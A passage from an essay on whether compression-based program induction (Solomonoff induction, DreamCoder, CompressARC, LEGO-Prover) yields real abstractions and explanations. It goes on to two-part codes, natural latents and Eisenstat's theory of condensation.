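A critic might object that *map* and *fold* are already powerful ideas that took programmers a long time to appreciate. Ellis and colleagues tested this objection by starting the system with a primitive for recursion and a few operations from the 1959 programming language Lisp, including taking the first item of a list, taking the rest of the list, and adding an item at the front. They gave it 20 exercises like those in introductory programming courses.

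DreamCoder solved all 20 tasks. It first built *fold*, then its reverse, *unfold*, which grows a list from a starting value. It then defined its other recursive functions in terms of these two. Programmers had already identified *fold* and *unfold* as the most basic operations of this kind.

This is the strongest of the results, because the starting set was small and Lisp's designers hadn't chosen it with these exercises in mind. But the run took about five days on 64 processors for 20 beginner's exercises. Ellis and colleagues ran the Lisp and physics experiments separately, so no single run went from the Lisp operations to Coulomb's law, though the two results together suggest that such a run is possible in principle. They would rather give such systems rich, general-purpose tools at the start than try to learn so much from so little.

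### What DreamCoder did without its library

Ellis and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time to find out which mattered. The full system solved nearly 100% of the test problems both in drawing pictures and in planning towers of toy blocks. Every version missing the library or the network solved at most 60%, as did every other method they tried.

Some of the tested versions stored whole solutions as new primitives instead of compressing out the shared parts. These versions, which could copy solutions without abstracting from them, did worse than the full system. This comparison is the most relevant to the argument about abstraction because it shows that the benefit didn't come just from remembering old answers.

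On text-editing problems, such as turning "Grace Hopper" into "G.H.", DreamCoder solved 3.7% before learning and 79.6% afterwards, with ten minutes for each problem. (The figure before learning is for a system that had neither a library nor a trained network, so we can't credit the whole gain to the library.)

Deeper libraries, in which components call other components, were also associated with more solved problems (correlation 0.79). This is weaker evidence than the removal tests, because library depth and the number of solved problems both increase during training, so they would be correlated even if depth contributed nothing.

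### Libraries that nobody reuses

Later systems used large language models, neural networks trained on huge amounts of text and code, to write components. Two of these systems reportedly got better results on mathematics because of their growing libraries. In *Library Learning Doesn't*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) checked whether the two systems ever reused their components.

The first system, LEGO-Prover, writes mathematical proofs that a computer can verify. It had produced and stored more than 20,000 lemmas (small proven results) for later use. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues looked at the logs of the final, successful attempts and found that only 1,233 lemmas had been available to the part that writes the proofs. Only one of these appeared word for word in two solutions, and none appeared in three.

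The second, TroVE, writes Python functions to answer competition problems. When Berlot-Attwell and colleagues reran it on 3,201 questions, it ended with 15 learned functions. It reused only two of them in correct answers. It reused a test for perfect squares once and a test for prime numbers twice.

They then disabled reuse. Without access to its library, TroVE did better on three of the four subjects, significantly on two. LEGO-Prover with a separate library for each problem solved only one problem fewer than the normal version, though this test used just 12 problems. The researchers suggest that the systems had improved by correcting their own mistakes and taking a vote among many attempts.

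LEGO-Prover's designers said that many lemmas were useful as examples to imitate, even when the system couldn't reuse them directly. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025), in *LLM Library Learning Fails*, tested this with three language models. They measured what fraction of a lemma's words would have to change for the lemma to appear inside a proof. Lemmas that LEGO-Prover retrieved from its library resembled a single proof more closely than other lemmas did, so the system was making some use of them. But retrieved lemmas were no more likely than the others to resemble two proofs.

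LEGO-Prover also does much more computation per attempt than the simpler method that Berlot-Attwell and colleagues compared it with, which asks a language model to turn an informal proof directly into a formal one. They estimate about six times as much for GPT-4o and 14 times for o3-mini. Here are the percentages of problems solved:

| Model and share of the test set | Simpler method | LEGO-Prover, same number of attempts | LEGO-Prover, same budget |
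|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, all | 35.9 | 25.8 | 17.5 |
| GPT-4o, 20% | 23.1 | 29.3 | 23.8 |
| GPT-4o, 10% | 25.0 | 29.2 | 22.2 |
| o3-mini, 10% | 19.4 | 27.8 | 15.3 |

With the same budget, the advantage disappears. The samples for the more expensive models were small. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may reuse more.

These results are strong evidence against the claim that a system learns abstractions whenever it accumulates a library. They are much weaker evidence against the claim that *compression* produces abstractions, because these systems didn't choose their components by compression. LEGO-Prover stored lemmas that a language model had proposed as potentially useful. A definition that a system uses only once adds more length than it saves, so a rule like DreamCoder's would have rejected nearly all of the 20,000 lemmas.

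The problems may also have offered little to reuse. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues tentatively conclude that TroVE's questions are too diverse, and that Python's standard libraries already contain most of what the questions have in common. If so, learning nothing new was the right result, because a component that the language already supplies in a short form isn't worth defining again. This reasoning doesn't apply to LEGO-Prover, which stored thousands of lemmas and then didn't reuse them.

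For future systems, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues recommend methods that look for shared structure in the code itself, as DreamCoder's abstraction phase does. They also suggest training language models with a reward for compression.

### Compressing a single puzzle

DreamCoder needs many tasks to find what they share. Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, tried compression on one puzzle at a time, with no other training data. The puzzles come from the ARC-AGI-1 test, and each shows a few pairs of colored grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid.

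Their idea is to look for a short program that prints the whole puzzle, with the missing answer filled in any way at all. If the shortest program has captured the rule, its answer should be correct. Searching all programs would take far too long, so Liao and Gu use a fixed program with blanks to fill in. It feeds random numbers through a small neural network, which assigns probabilities to the colors of each cell. Training adjusts the network and the distribution of its input to minimize the sum of two quantities:

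- the information in the input, measured by how far its distribution has moved from pure noise
- the bits needed to correct the network's output wherever it doesn't match the known grids

Their system, CompressARC, solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles and 34.75% of the training puzzles, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle. That 20% is a lot for a method trained only on the puzzle it is solving. A standard image network with the same restriction solved 0.75%. OpenAI's o3 had scored 87.5% in 2024, but on a different set of puzzles and after training on internet-scale data.

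In one puzzle, a grid is divided into boxes, and the solver has to color each outer box according to its side, with red for up, blue for down, and so on. By the end of training, nearly all the information in the network's input was in four of 18 blocks of numbers. Two of these blocks recorded where the dividing lines were in each example. Another held a table matching directions with colors, which the network stored once and used for every example. This saves space the way a definition does, on a very small scale.

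But the network had a block for matching directions with colors before it saw the puzzle. Liao and Gu had given it such a block for almost every combination of example, color, direction, row and column, so learning the table meant choosing an existing block and filling it in. They also designed the network to treat all colors alike, as well as all rotations, reflections and orderings of the examples. Its operations include shifting a picture by one cell and carrying a maximum along a row. They say they engineered all this heavily and used the training puzzles to improve the design, although CompressARC itself never trains on those puzzles.

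The symmetries also affect which solutions have short descriptions in this system. The network treats all colors and directions alike, so its weights can't specify that red goes with "up". That information has to go through the input, where it adds bits to the description. The weights aren't counted in its length, although there are about 76,000 of them and they're different for every puzzle.

Liao and Gu justify leaving out the weights by saying that other parts take up most of the program's length. This is hard to accept, because the weights would take 76,000 bits even at one bit each, while seven grids of 10 by 10 cells take only about 2,300 bits to write out in full. That figure uses the count in *MADIL* (2025), which also applies compression to these puzzles, of log2 10 bits, or about 3.3, for each cell of a ten-color grid. *MADIL* instead minimizes the length of the model plus the length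 of the data given the model, so a more complicated model is better only if it shortens the data by more than it lengthens the model. CompressARC's success therefore depends on compression within a carefully designed network. The 0.75% result doesn't separate the effect of compression from that of the design, because the network that produced it had a different design as well as a different training goal.

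The critics' complaint about built-in limits also applies to CompressARC. Liao and Gu found that it can usually extend a pattern over a short distance but not a long one, because of the operations in its layers. They would have preferred a more general network that can imitate a computer, but such networks are hard to train. CompressARC therefore doesn't search a universal language. Like the learner that can't detect alternation, it can't learn some simple patterns however much data it gets.

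### Does any of this support Solomonoff induction?

Sterkenburg points out that every computable predictor counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction on some machine. The success of DreamCoder and CompressARC is therefore not evidence for Solomonoff induction merely because they can be counted as approximations of it.

We can build a universal machine that favors a terrible predictor, such as one that always gives a 90% probability to the next bit being different from the last. On this machine, the code for imitating that predictor is the single bit 1, and the code for imitating anything else begins with a thousand zeros. If we approximate the machine's universal prior by leaving out all codes longer than 500 bits, only the terrible predictor remains. As we raise the limit, the approximation eventually includes everything else and approaches the universal prior, so it's an approximation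 in the usual sense.

By this standard, DreamCoder approximates Solomonoff induction, but so do LEGO-Prover and the image network that solved 0.75% of the puzzles. Anyone who treats DreamCoder's success as evidence for Solomonoff induction would also have to treat the other two systems' failures as evidence against it.

Sterkenburg makes a similar point about neural networks. Mingard and colleagues found that networks with randomly chosen weights tend to compute functions that are simple by the standard of a common file-compression method. They suggested that the theory of Solomonoff induction might help explain why trained networks generalize so well. Sterkenburg finds the result interesting but doubts that the universal prior adds anything to it. In his view, they have identified one particular preference that suits some data and not others, and we still need to know which data it suits.

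The terrible predictor qualifies only because somebody designed a machine around it. A defender can avoid this trick by fixing an ordinary programming language before looking at the tasks. "Search the short programs in this language" is then definite advice, and it can fail. DreamCoder's experiment with Lisp comes fairly close, since most of the starting language was 60 years old. But Ellis and colleagues chose which operations to include, already knowing what programmers had built from them.

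But when advice like this works, it shows that the exercises have short solutions in Lisp once a system has a few well-chosen components. It doesn't show that a mixture of all programs is the right ideal, because DreamCoder never used such a mixture and lacks the guarantee that makes the ideal special.

The result about *fold* doesn't depend on ideal Solomonoff induction. The starting language didn't include *fold*, and a system designed to shorten its programs added it. Kaye's argument implies that this shouldn't happen, at least if a concept has to be in the alphabet before a program can use it.

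## Does a program that predicts well contain an explanation?

Programmers recognized what DreamCoder had built because they already knew *fold*. A component that nobody recognizes might shorten programs just as much, yet people might learn nothing from it. This is Kaye's second claim, and it concerns discovery in sense (c), which is producing a concept that a person can read and use in explanations.

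Kaye argues that meaningful symbols already contain the knowledge. Kaye adds that without them we can't translate a program into words, so we can't learn anything from it even if it fits the data.

People have learned to read a code that nobody designed, the genetic code. In 1960, biologists knew that RNA has four letters, but not which letters stand for which parts of a protein. The next year, Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei added RNA made only of the letter U to a cell extract, which then produced a chain of a single building block, phenylalanine. This showed that a run of Us means phenylalanine, and biologists worked out the rest of the code within a few years. But they needed many experiments, and they already knew what proteins were. A Solomonoff inductor outputs only probabilities, so it does none of this work of interpretation.

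### An oracle that explains nothing

A critic in the 2011 LessWrong thread *Bayesianism versus Critical Rationalism* accused Solomonoff induction of instrumentalism, the view that theories are only tools for making predictions. The critic said that the method searches for a compact description of the data and counts it as a theory, regardless of how good an explanation it is. The critic expected it to do well for a while and then go wrong in random and perverse ways.

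The loss bound answers part of this objection, because it means the inductor can't keep making wrong predictions forever on data that a deterministic program generates. But a method can predict perfectly and still explain nothing, so the bound doesn't answer the main objection.

In *The Theory of Everything*, the first chapter of a 1997 book, the physicist David Deutsch imagines that an extraterrestrial scientist gives us an oracle that predicts the outcome of any possible experiment but provides no explanations. Engineers could describe a spaceship to it and learn that the ship will explode on take-off, but they still wouldn't know why or what to change.

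They could ask about other designs until one works. But a hundred yes-or-no choices allow 2^100 designs, and asking about all of them at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years. An engineer who understands that the fuel line burst can change the fuel line without searching through all those designs.

In *The Fabric of Reality*, the book that contains this chapter, Deutsch adds that the physical world is already such an oracle. We can learn the result of any experiment by performing it, but that doesn't give us an explanation of the result.

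This comparison helps the defenders more than Deutsch may have intended, because people have found explanations by experimenting on nature, which is this kind of oracle. They could study a program the same way, and more easily, because they can copy it, stop it at any step, or change one instruction and see how the output changes.

The critic in *Bayesianism versus Critical Rationalism* also claimed that predictive success requires underlying explanations. If that's true, programs that predict well must contain explanations. The oracle story depends on successful prediction being possible without an explanation, so a critic can't consistently use both arguments against the inductor.

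Deutsch (2016) makes a more careful claim, that "strictly explanationless predictions cannot exist." To be testable, a theory has to explain why a particular experiment would test it, which means explaining what else could spoil the result. Suppose somebody bumps the camera during the mirror experiment, and the next picture contradicts the program's prediction. Whether the picture counts against the law of reflection depends on how the bump affected the camera.

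The inductor only has to predict the film, which doesn't require answering that question. A program with separate parts for the light and the camera could still help answer it. After the bump, a short correction to the camera part would fit the new pictures, while correcting the law of reflection would probably take more bits. Such a program contains some of the explanation that Deutsch requires, but one that mixes the two parts together doesn't.

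### From code to a claim about the world

Another objection is that a program alone doesn't show what exists. A line of code that multiplies two numbers could be calculating a force from a mass and an acceleration, or a voltage from a current and a resistance. Programmers tell these apart by the variable names, but the names don't affect what the program does, and the inductor's programs don't need any. So a person has to interpret the code to conclude that there are electrons.

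Knowing the source of a program's output helps us interpret the program. If changing a number in the program moves the bright line on the film, and we know the camera was pointing at a beam of light, we have good reason to think the number represents something about the beam.

The program may also need parts that represent things the camera can't see. Suppose the lab films a billiard table with a board over the middle. A ball rolls under one edge of the board and comes out at another. To predict where and when it will come out, a program has to keep some information about the ball while it's out of sight. That information has much the same function as the idea that the ball is still there.

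But as soon as the ball disappears, the program could instead calculate where and when a ball will appear, and store only that. A program that stores the ball's position treats the ball as rolling under the board, while this one treats the old ball as gone and a new one as about to appear. Two models can make the same testable predictions with completely different internal structures, a problem that *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) traces to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine.

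If both programs always predict the same film, no amount of film can change the ratio of their weights. If the first is 20 bits shorter, it will always have about a million times as much weight as the second. That ratio depends on the reference machine, so it is evidence that the ball persists only if programs that are shorter on that machine are more likely to be true. A physicist would lift the board and look, but the inductor can't. If someone else lifts it while the film is running, the second program needs extra code to match what the film shows.

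Physicists also face theories they can't tell apart by experiment, and they tend to prefer the simpler one too. So what we can learn from a successful theory is a general problem, and it would remain even if the inductor wrote its programs in English.

Even when a program has parts that match the causes, people may be unable to find them. Abram Demski (2025), in *Condensation*, points out that the shortest program for some data could be "an incomprehensible mess", because the mathematics selects only for compression. He suspects that many people instead imagine something like a beautiful scientific theory.

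Neural networks give some idea of how hard such a program might be to read, since nobody assigns meanings to their internal numbers. In *Elementary Condensation*, Kirchner (2026) trained a small network on three-word sequences, each on a single topic, either animals or tools. A weighted sum of the network's internal numbers gave the topic with perfect accuracy, but Kirchner already knew the topics and was looking for them.

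In a harder test, Kirchner used a *sparse autoencoder* on openings of children's stories. This method searches a network's internal numbers for patterns that are active only occasionally. From 12 examples of each pattern, a language model wrote a one-line description and used it to predict which new texts would activate the pattern. For the eight best patterns, its predictions were right 62% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. For a pattern that responds to "once upon a time there was a", they were right 95% of the time. So people can learn to read parts of a predictor even if nobody built in the meanings, but most of these descriptions were barely better than guessing.

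### Are good explanations hard to vary?

One participant in *Bayesianism versus Critical Rationalism* replied that demanding good explanations isn't very helpful without saying what makes one good or how a machine could recognize it. Another gave Deutsch's answer from *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), that a good explanation is hard to change if it must still solve the same problem.

Deutsch's best-known example is the Greek myth that winter comes because the goddess Demeter is sad about her daughter's absence. We could replace Demeter with another god, or her sadness with anger, and the myth would account for winter equally well. The modern explanation is that the Earth's axis is tilted, so each hemisphere gets less sunlight for part of the year. If we changed the tilt in this explanation, it would predict the wrong seasons. The explanation also implies that the two hemispheres have opposite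 seasons.

Solomonoff induction already captures some of this. Suppose a program for the seasons includes one of 1,000 gods and one of 1,000 motives, neither of which affects the output. Specifying them takes about 20 bits. A program that leaves them out is 20 bits shorter, so it has about a million times the weight of any particular version of the myth. (All the versions together weigh about as much as the shorter program, but none of them gets much by itself.)

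However, some programs are hard to vary but explain nothing. "Print these 1,000 angles" stops fitting the data if we change a single angle. Deutsch could answer that the list doesn't explain the angles, so there is no explanation to vary. That seems right, but then we can use the criterion only to compare explanations, not to determine whether a program contains one.

Short programs in general are hard to vary. By the coding theorem, a finite string can't have many programs that are nearly as short as its shortest one. If we could freely change 20 bits of a program without affecting its output, about a million programs of the same length would produce that output, and the shortest would have to be roughly 20 bits shorter. Demski's incomprehensible mess is therefore as hard to vary as a beautiful theory of the same length.

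Deutsch identified a real fault in bad explanations, and weighting programs by length already penalizes it. But to find an explanation inside a program, we need a way to separate the general rule from the details of the data.

### Separating the rule from the noise

A *two-part code* describes data in two steps. The first part describes a set S of strings that includes the data x, and the second picks x out of that set. Since this is one way of describing x,

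K(x) ≤ K(S) + log2 |S| + O(1),

where K(S) is the length of the shortest program that lists the set and |S| is the number of strings in it. The hope is that S contains the rule and the second part contains only noise.

Suppose a biased coin lands heads 700 times in 1,000 tosses, in no particular order. We'll take the number of tosses as given and ignore constants that depend on the reference machine. Here are three sets that contain the record:

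| Set | Bits for the set | Bits to pick out the record | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All records of 1,000 tosses | about 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| All records with exactly 700 heads | 10 | 876 | 886 |
| This record only | 886 | 0 | 886 |

The first set is too broad because it misses the bias. The other two are *optimal*, meaning that their totals match K(x) up to a constant, but the third treats every toss as part of the rule. In *Algorithmic information theory*, Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) therefore choose the simplest optimal set. The shortest program for that set is the *algorithmic minimal sufficient statistic*. Here that program specifies "700 heads" in ten bits, and the other 876 bits are noise.

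The result depends on the particular record. If all 700 heads came before the 300 tails, a very short program would print the whole record, and the exact order would become part of the rule. The set of all records with 700 heads would no longer be optimal, since picking this record out of the set would still take 876 bits.

Grünwald and Vitányi also describe sending a picture of rain over a channel with limited capacity. The sender can say that the picture shows rain and let the receiver place the drops at random. The new picture won't match the original drop for drop, but it will serve the same purpose.

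If this worked for the mirror film, the rule would include the geometry, while the noise would include the direction of each beam. A reader could then ignore most of the program. But the definition allows a much less useful division. Suppose the film's shortest program is 7,000 bits long and finishes within 2^60 steps. Now consider this set:

*every film that some 7,000-bit program prints within 2^60 steps.*

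The set has at most 2^7000 members, so 7,000 bits are enough to pick out our film. Describing the set takes perhaps a few dozen more, mostly for the two numbers and the instruction to run all the programs. The total is within a few dozen bits of the shortest possible, so the set is optimal if we allow that much slack. It's also far simpler than any set defined in terms of lines and mirrors. All the geometry is now in the 7,000 bits that pick out the film, which were supposed to hold only noise.

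*On Kolmogorov Structure Functions* (2024) claims that if a string contains little information about which programs halt, its best two-part description hardly improves when we allow more complicated sets. The paper concludes that this theory isn't about strings from the physical world, and that two-part codes need restrictions.

The theory does give complicated models for some rare strings. *Algorithmic Statistics* (Gács, Tromp and Vitányi) studies strings whose simplest adequate model is at least as complex as the string. *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection* (Vereshchagin and Vitányi) reports that Leonid Levin never published on the topic because he didn't believe strings with much information about which programs halt could exist in the world.

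Even for the unusual strings, the model contains nothing like the concept of an angle. According to *On the equivalence between minimal sufficient statistics, minimal typical models* (2009), the minimal statistic can determine which programs up to a certain length halt, and it can also contain noise. Using functions instead of sets doesn't avoid the problem, because the same results hold for functions up to a logarithmic term, according to Vitányi's *Meaningful Information*.

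Restricting the class of theories does solve the problem in practice. People who use the *minimum description length principle* also minimize the total length of the two parts, but they first choose a limited class of theories, such as polynomials or Markov chains (in which each symbol depends on a few earlier ones). If we allow only theories about a coin's bias, "about 70% heads" is the rule and the order of the tosses is noise.

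But then a person has decided what kinds of rules there are, much as the builders of Popper's induction machine did. The choice of reference machine can also change K(S) by up to the length of an interpreter, and even a 100-bit interpreter is ten times as long as the rule for the coin.

### Concepts that two learners must share

Wentworth and Lorell ask when one learner's concepts are guaranteed to translate into another's, and they don't use program lengths. Their learners, Alice and Bob, assign the same probabilities to what they observe but may explain it with different *latent variables*, quantities they don't observe directly.

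Suppose the lab makes many films of the mirror and tilts it to a new, randomly chosen angle before each one. Alice thinks about each film in terms of the tilt. Call the first half of a film X1 and the second half X2. The tilt is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once we know the tilt, X1 gives no further information about X2.
- **Redundancy:** we can work out the tilt from X1 alone, and also from X2 alone.

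Both conditions hold here, at least approximately. The beams come from random directions, so the two halves have only the tilt in common, and 500 pictures are more than enough to measure that tilt.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that any latent variables Bob uses then determine the tilt, as long as they also satisfy mediation. Mediation requires all the information that the halves share to go through Bob's variables, and the tilt is part of that information. Someone who knew the values of his variables could therefore calculate the tilt, even if Bob has never thought of an angle.

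They also prove that only natural latents come with this guarantee. Bob could use X1 as his latent variable, because once we know X1, learning it again adds no information about X2. By the same reasoning, he could use X2. So if Alice's concept has to follow from whatever latent Bob uses, it has to follow from each half alone, which is the redundancy condition.

The theorem allows for small errors. In an example from Wentworth and Lorell, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then does the same with a second batch of 1,000 flips. After seeing the second batch, she has an average uncertainty of about 0.058 bits about which side came up more often in the first. The theorem then implies that anyone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that first result.

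This gives defenders a partial answer to Kaye. Suppose a program predicts the films as well as Alice does, and we stop it halfway through one. What it prints next depends on its memory and the input it hasn't read yet. Its memory therefore satisfies mediation, so we could in principle calculate the tilt from it, even if every symbol in the program is meaningless to us.

But a program that memorizes all the pixels of the first half also passes this test, because we can calculate the tilt from the pixels. The theorem guarantees only that a translation exists, not that it's short or that anyone can find it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that learners who want to communicate still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

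The reference machine doesn't appear in the theorem, but two inductors with different machines may make different predictions about the first few films. If a computable process chooses the tilts and beams, their predictions converge, and the theorem then applies approximately to later films.

The learners also have to agree on how to divide the data. This is a weak requirement here, because cutting a film in half takes no knowledge of mirrors. But if we treat each pixel as a separate variable, we can't infer the tilt from a single pixel, and the redundancy condition fails. Some data have no useful natural latent under the obvious division. For instance, a mother's and a daughter's heights are correlated, but neither height alone determines the genes and habits they share.

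### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's *Condensation: A Theory of Concepts* (2025) deals with many concepts at once, some broader than others. Demski explains it with the analogy of an information desk, where visitors ask one or more questions and a clerk fetches every notebook with a label that matches any of them. The only goal is to minimize the total amount of text in the notebooks the clerk fetches.

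Suppose one notebook is about fluids and another is about animal populations, and both need differential equations. If each notebook explains the equations separately, the clerk has to fetch the explanation twice for a visitor who asks about both subjects. It's better to put the explanation in a third notebook with both labels. Putting everything into one big notebook is worse, because the clerk then has to fetch all of it for every question.

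In Kirchner's example, a coin flip chooses a topic, animals or tools. Three more flips choose three words, each "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals, or "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools. The whole sequence contains four bits, one for the topic and one for each word.

Now suppose someone asks about the first two words, which together contain three bits. If we store each word separately, we have to read four bits to answer, because both entries include the topic. If we store the topic once, with a label for all three words, we read only three. If we label the topic as relevant only to the second and third words, the first word's entry has to include it too, so we read four bits again. A compressed file that mixes the four bits together is as short as possible, but we have to read all of it even to find the first word.

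A condensation is *perfect* if answering any set of questions takes only as many bits as the answers contain. According to *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026), this requires that each observation a concept applies to is enough by itself to determine that concept and the broader ones above it. For example, knowing that one word is "cat" is enough to determine the topic. The concepts must also satisfy independence conditions, so that narrower concepts are related only through the broader ones.

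Eisenstat proved that any two perfect condensations of the same variables correspond. Given a concept from one and all the broader concepts above it, we can calculate the matching group in the other, and vice versa. If the condensations are only nearly perfect, some of the information may be in neighboring concepts instead. Gillen and Chiang show that the agreement theorem for natural latents is a special case, with one shared concept and no levels.

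Eisenstat (2026), in *Research directions in condensation*, expects the concepts in two nearly perfect condensations to match one to one only if the concepts apply to sufficiently different sets of observations. Otherwise, a small group of concepts in one condensation determines each concept in the other. In a picture of a tree, for instance, one variable might describe the tree's position and another the shape of a large branch. If locating the tree also requires measuring the branch, the two concepts are hard to separate.

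The theory still needs realistic examples. In one of Eisenstat's examples, each observation is the sum of rolls of two dice with unknown biases, and he says he would like less artificial ones. Demski adds that some data have no perfect or even approximately perfect condensation, and that the theory doesn't account for the computation needed to use the notebooks.

Kirchner tried the scoring method on real language models and got sensible rankings on children's stories. On random passages from the web, though, no method did noticeably better than storing each word separately. Kirchner suspects this is because the variables were positions in the passage, such as "third word", and the third words of random passages have little in common. Grammatical units such as noun phrases might work better, but a person would have to supply the grammar. Kirchner hasn't tested whether two good condensations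 find the same concepts.

Demski says that Eisenstat avoids calling his variables "observations" because dividing observations into variables already puts a conceptual frame on them. So two learners who divide the film differently may condense it into different concepts, and the theorem doesn't determine which division is right.

The published theory uses probabilities, so it doesn't need a reference machine once the learners agree on them. Eisenstat is also working on a version based on Kolmogorov complexity, which could apply to a single string, such as one film, without a probability distribution. In that version, the lengths of the notebooks would again depend on the reference machine.
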